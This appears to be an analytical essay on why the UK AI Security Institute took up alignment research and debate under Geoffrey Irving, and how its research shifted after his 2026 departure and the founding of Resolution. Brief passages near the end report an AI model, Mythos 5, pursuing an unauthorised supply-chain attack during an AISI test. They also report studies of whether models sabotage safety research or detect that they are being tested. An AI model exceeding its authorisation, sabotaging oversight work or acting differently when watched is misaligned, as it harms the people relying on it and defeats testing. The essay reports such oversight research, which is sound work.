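The gap in alignment theory is the same everywhere, and it might be enough to make a government pay for research. But anyone can read a proof published in London, so one institute's work reduces the need for another's, which may explain why more governments don't fund it. Irving advises other institutes to do some research of their own to build technical skill, but not to try to evaluate every risk, as AISI nearly does. He would rather they pooled their evidence. He also found that other governments listened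 more to research by METR or Apollo Research when AISI presented it alongside its own.

Governments that can rely on AISI have less reason to copy it, so the fact that they haven't is only weak evidence against the gap explanation. Canada's support for a British fund is some evidence for that explanation, because it suggests that Canadian officials also thought the field needed money and saw no need to build their own team of theorists.

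### What was under way before Irving arrived

Irving agreed to join AISI in December 2023 and started in April 2024. AISI's leaders may have consulted him in between, so plans they announced during those months could already reflect his views.

The founding paper made foundational safety research one of AISI's functions in November 2023, but there is little sign that any alignment or safety-case research was under way by the spring of 2024, which suggests that the instruction was not enough by itself. The taskforce had worked with Redwood Research, which is best known for its research on AI control, so its leaders were already interested in loss of control. But AISI's early announcements were mostly about testing and partnerships. Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI took on 23 researchers and began to test models before release. In February it explained its approach to evaluations,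 in April it released its testing software, Inspect, and in May it published a first set of results on models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities. None of the eight posts on its blog from February to May 2024 was about alignment or safety cases.

This does not show that AISI would have ignored the subject without Irving. Research takes months to publish, and a new institute with a few dozen researchers had good reason to start with tests, which ministers could use immediately. Hogarth's February progress report promised foundational research, but Irving had already agreed to join by then.

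Work on safety cases began soon after he arrived, which is consistent with his having caused it, but several other things changed in the same few months. AISI appointed Jade Leung as chief technology officer between February and May 2024, and the Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build its research capability and programme of work. Companies signed the Seoul commitments in May, which created a need for a way to judge their promises. The technical team had also grown to more than 30 people, so AISI could take on projects it had previously been too small to do. Any of these changes might have led to research on safety cases that summer, even under a different research director.

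Irving also did not control the agenda alone. Nate Burnikell had been Head of Safety in the 2023 taskforce. He later ran AISI's Research Unit as deputy director and "set research strategy" in that job, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Irving's plans presumably needed Burnikell's support, or at least Leung's.

The timing of Irving's arrival is stronger evidence about why AISI chose debate than about why it began studying alignment. A bigger team, a new chief technology officer and company promises could each have led AISI to study alignment, but none of them is a reason to prefer debate to other methods. AISI's announcements show no sign of work on debate before Irving joined, and by the summer of 2025 it had an Alignment Team that was writing almost entirely about debate.

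### The departures of 2026

Irving left around June 2026 because his partner wanted to return to the United States. Since he did not leave over a dispute about research, his departure is a fairly good test of his influence. The work on debate should have shrunk after he left if it depended on him, but someone else should have continued it if AISI did it to fill a gap, carry out its mandate or prepare for companies' safety cases.

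The test would be better if Irving had been the only one to leave and had left completely. In *Reflections on AISI* he promised to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. Jacob Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts and others from the Alignment Team went with him. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. His departure may be one reason AISI did not expect to run a similar fund again in 2026. If so, the missing second round is weaker evidence against the gap explanation.

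AISI's other leaders changed too. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott, in autumn 2025. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. Henry de Zoete then became director and Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). UKTN also describes DSIT, AISI's original department, as "now scrapped", which would explain why the government's website lists AISI under the Cabinet Office.

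Leung had divided her time between AISI and Downing Street since August 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of AISI and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Both new leaders helped to create AISI, so if its research now moves away from alignment theory, it won't be under outsiders with a different view of what the institute is for. De Zoete led the work of setting it up while he was Rishi Sunak's adviser, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, and Burnikell has worked there from the beginning.

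It is unclear who replaced Irving. In June AISI, which had about 200 people, advertised for a director and a chief research officer to run it as equals, with the research officer in charge of scientific direction. The research officer would earn £230,000 to £240,000, according to AISI's *Chief Research Officer*, and the director at most £162,500. Whoever takes the research post should have at least as much formal influence over research as Irving had. In October AISI was still inviting interest from possible research directors, and the directors who wrote to Andy Burnham in November were de Zoete and Burnikell. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones.

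### Resolution

Irving's new organisation launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that it combined researchers from AISI's Alignment Team with those of Timaeus, a small alignment theory organisation. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, and its head of research, Daniel Murfet, had left a tenured university post to work on it. After the launch, the founders discovered that a friend of Irving's had recently started a company called Sequent, and within two weeks they renamed theirs Resolution.

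Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and computing needs. The whole grant would be more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and almost twice AISI's annual budget, though the announcement does not give the number of years it covers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the foundation that critics of the 2023 taskforce had complained about. It agreed to the grant within six weeks of the first conversation.

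Debate is only part of Resolution's research. Its founders know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed on its own, so they are pursuing several, including scalable oversight, learning theory, game theory and the study of "personas", the clusters of character traits that models pick up in training. They hope that progress on one subject will fill gaps in another. For example, the theorems on prover-estimator debate show that certain strategies exist, but leave open whether ordinary training would find them, which learning theory might help to answer. Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and pursue goals. The team's members write in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that joining does not mean they endorse everything else the organisation does.

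Resolution's range of subjects suggests that Irving's preference for debate doesn't fully explain why AISI studied it. With far more money and nobody above him, he has made debate one approach among many. AISI's team was small and included people who knew complexity theory, so it made sense to concentrate on debate. Through the Alignment Project, AISI was already paying outsiders to study some of the subjects that Resolution now covers itself. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI's alignment team had bet on building up the field, whereas Resolution is betting more on using AI systems to automate research.

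Resolution's funding also bears on the gap explanation, because a foundation was willing to pay $160 million for alignment research outside the companies. The government was therefore not the only possible source of money, at least by 2026. The founders give two reasons for staying out of AI companies: they want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proves too hard, and they think safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Both are reasons to be independent of the companies, but neither requires working in government.

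### What AISI has studied since

AISI's blog is a misleading guide to what happened to debate. None of the 18 posts AISI published between mid-June and the end of October 2026 is about debate or safety cases. But AISI had not devoted a blog post to debate while Irving was there either, because the Alignment Team published its work in papers and on specialist forums. AISI's July 2026 correction to the paper on prover-estimator debate at least shows that the authors had not abandoned the subject.

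AISI last filed a blog post under safety cases in February 2025, 16 months before Irving left, so his departure cannot have caused the category to fall out of use. In May 2025, it filed its example safety case for misuse safeguards under red-teaming. This fits Irving's account of a single team that split into several.

Vacancies are better evidence of AISI's plans. In October 2026, *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed only one job under "Alignment", which was to lead work on how AI agents could cause harm and what might prevent it. The listing gave no sign that AISI meant to rebuild its old programme, as an advertisement for a debate theorist would have. But the shift towards studying harm from agents also began before Irving left. Early in 2026, AISI had announced a new team for the subject, with Benjamin Hilton hiring and Irving advising. AISI said that risk models for agents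 were far less developed than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that the team would use expertise from the national security community and concentrate on measures that the British government was well placed to carry out.

The other job with "alignment" in its title was in the Alignment Red Team. According to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, this team looks for hidden tendencies that could lead to a loss of control, studies whether models can tell when they are being tested, and tests frontier companies' models before release. Its work also dates back to Irving's time. In November 2025 AISI described alignment tests of three Claude models, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage safety research.

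Alignment research at AISI thus seems to have shifted from theory towards testing and practical measures, and his departure seems to have sped up a change that was already happening. AISI continued to work on alignment. Its June advertisement for a director listed alignment and control in its research agenda, and in August it was still offering Alignment Project grant holders help from its Alignment team.

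Each explanation can account for some of this, so less work on debate at AISI would not show which of the two is right. If recruits had brought the programme with them, one would expect it to shrink after AISI lost several of the people who knew most about debate. One would also expect it to shrink if AISI had been filling a gap, because others now fill it. Besides Resolution, an organisation called Arcadia Alignment has a scalable oversight team that runs experiments on debate, with Pfau as a mentor. A public body that wanted to do only what nobody else would do might reasonably leave the subject to them.

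The mandate explains the direction of the change better. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's arrival as a step away from safety and towards security and defence, as at similar institutes elsewhere. The agent team's use of national security expertise fits that view, but the 60 alignment grants AISI announced four months after Beaumont took over count against it. The change also fits the needs of frontier companies, since AISI has been testing the monitoring systems they use on their own agents and runs alignment tests on models they are about to release.

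Events may have mattered more than any of these. In 2025 AISI's researchers had to imagine an agent that would sabotage its owner's work. By October 2026 they were investigating why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during one of AISI's own tests. Researchers have less need to reason about hypothetical failures when they can study a real one, and ministers are more likely to ask about a failure that has happened.

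Irving left AISI only a few months ago, and he took longer than that to produce anything on debate there. A better test will come once the new head of research has settled in. If AISI hires an interpretability specialist and its Alignment Team then turns to interpretability, recruits will look more important to its choice of research than they do now. If a newcomer with no history in debate rebuilds the debate programme, the institute must have had its own reasons for wanting it.
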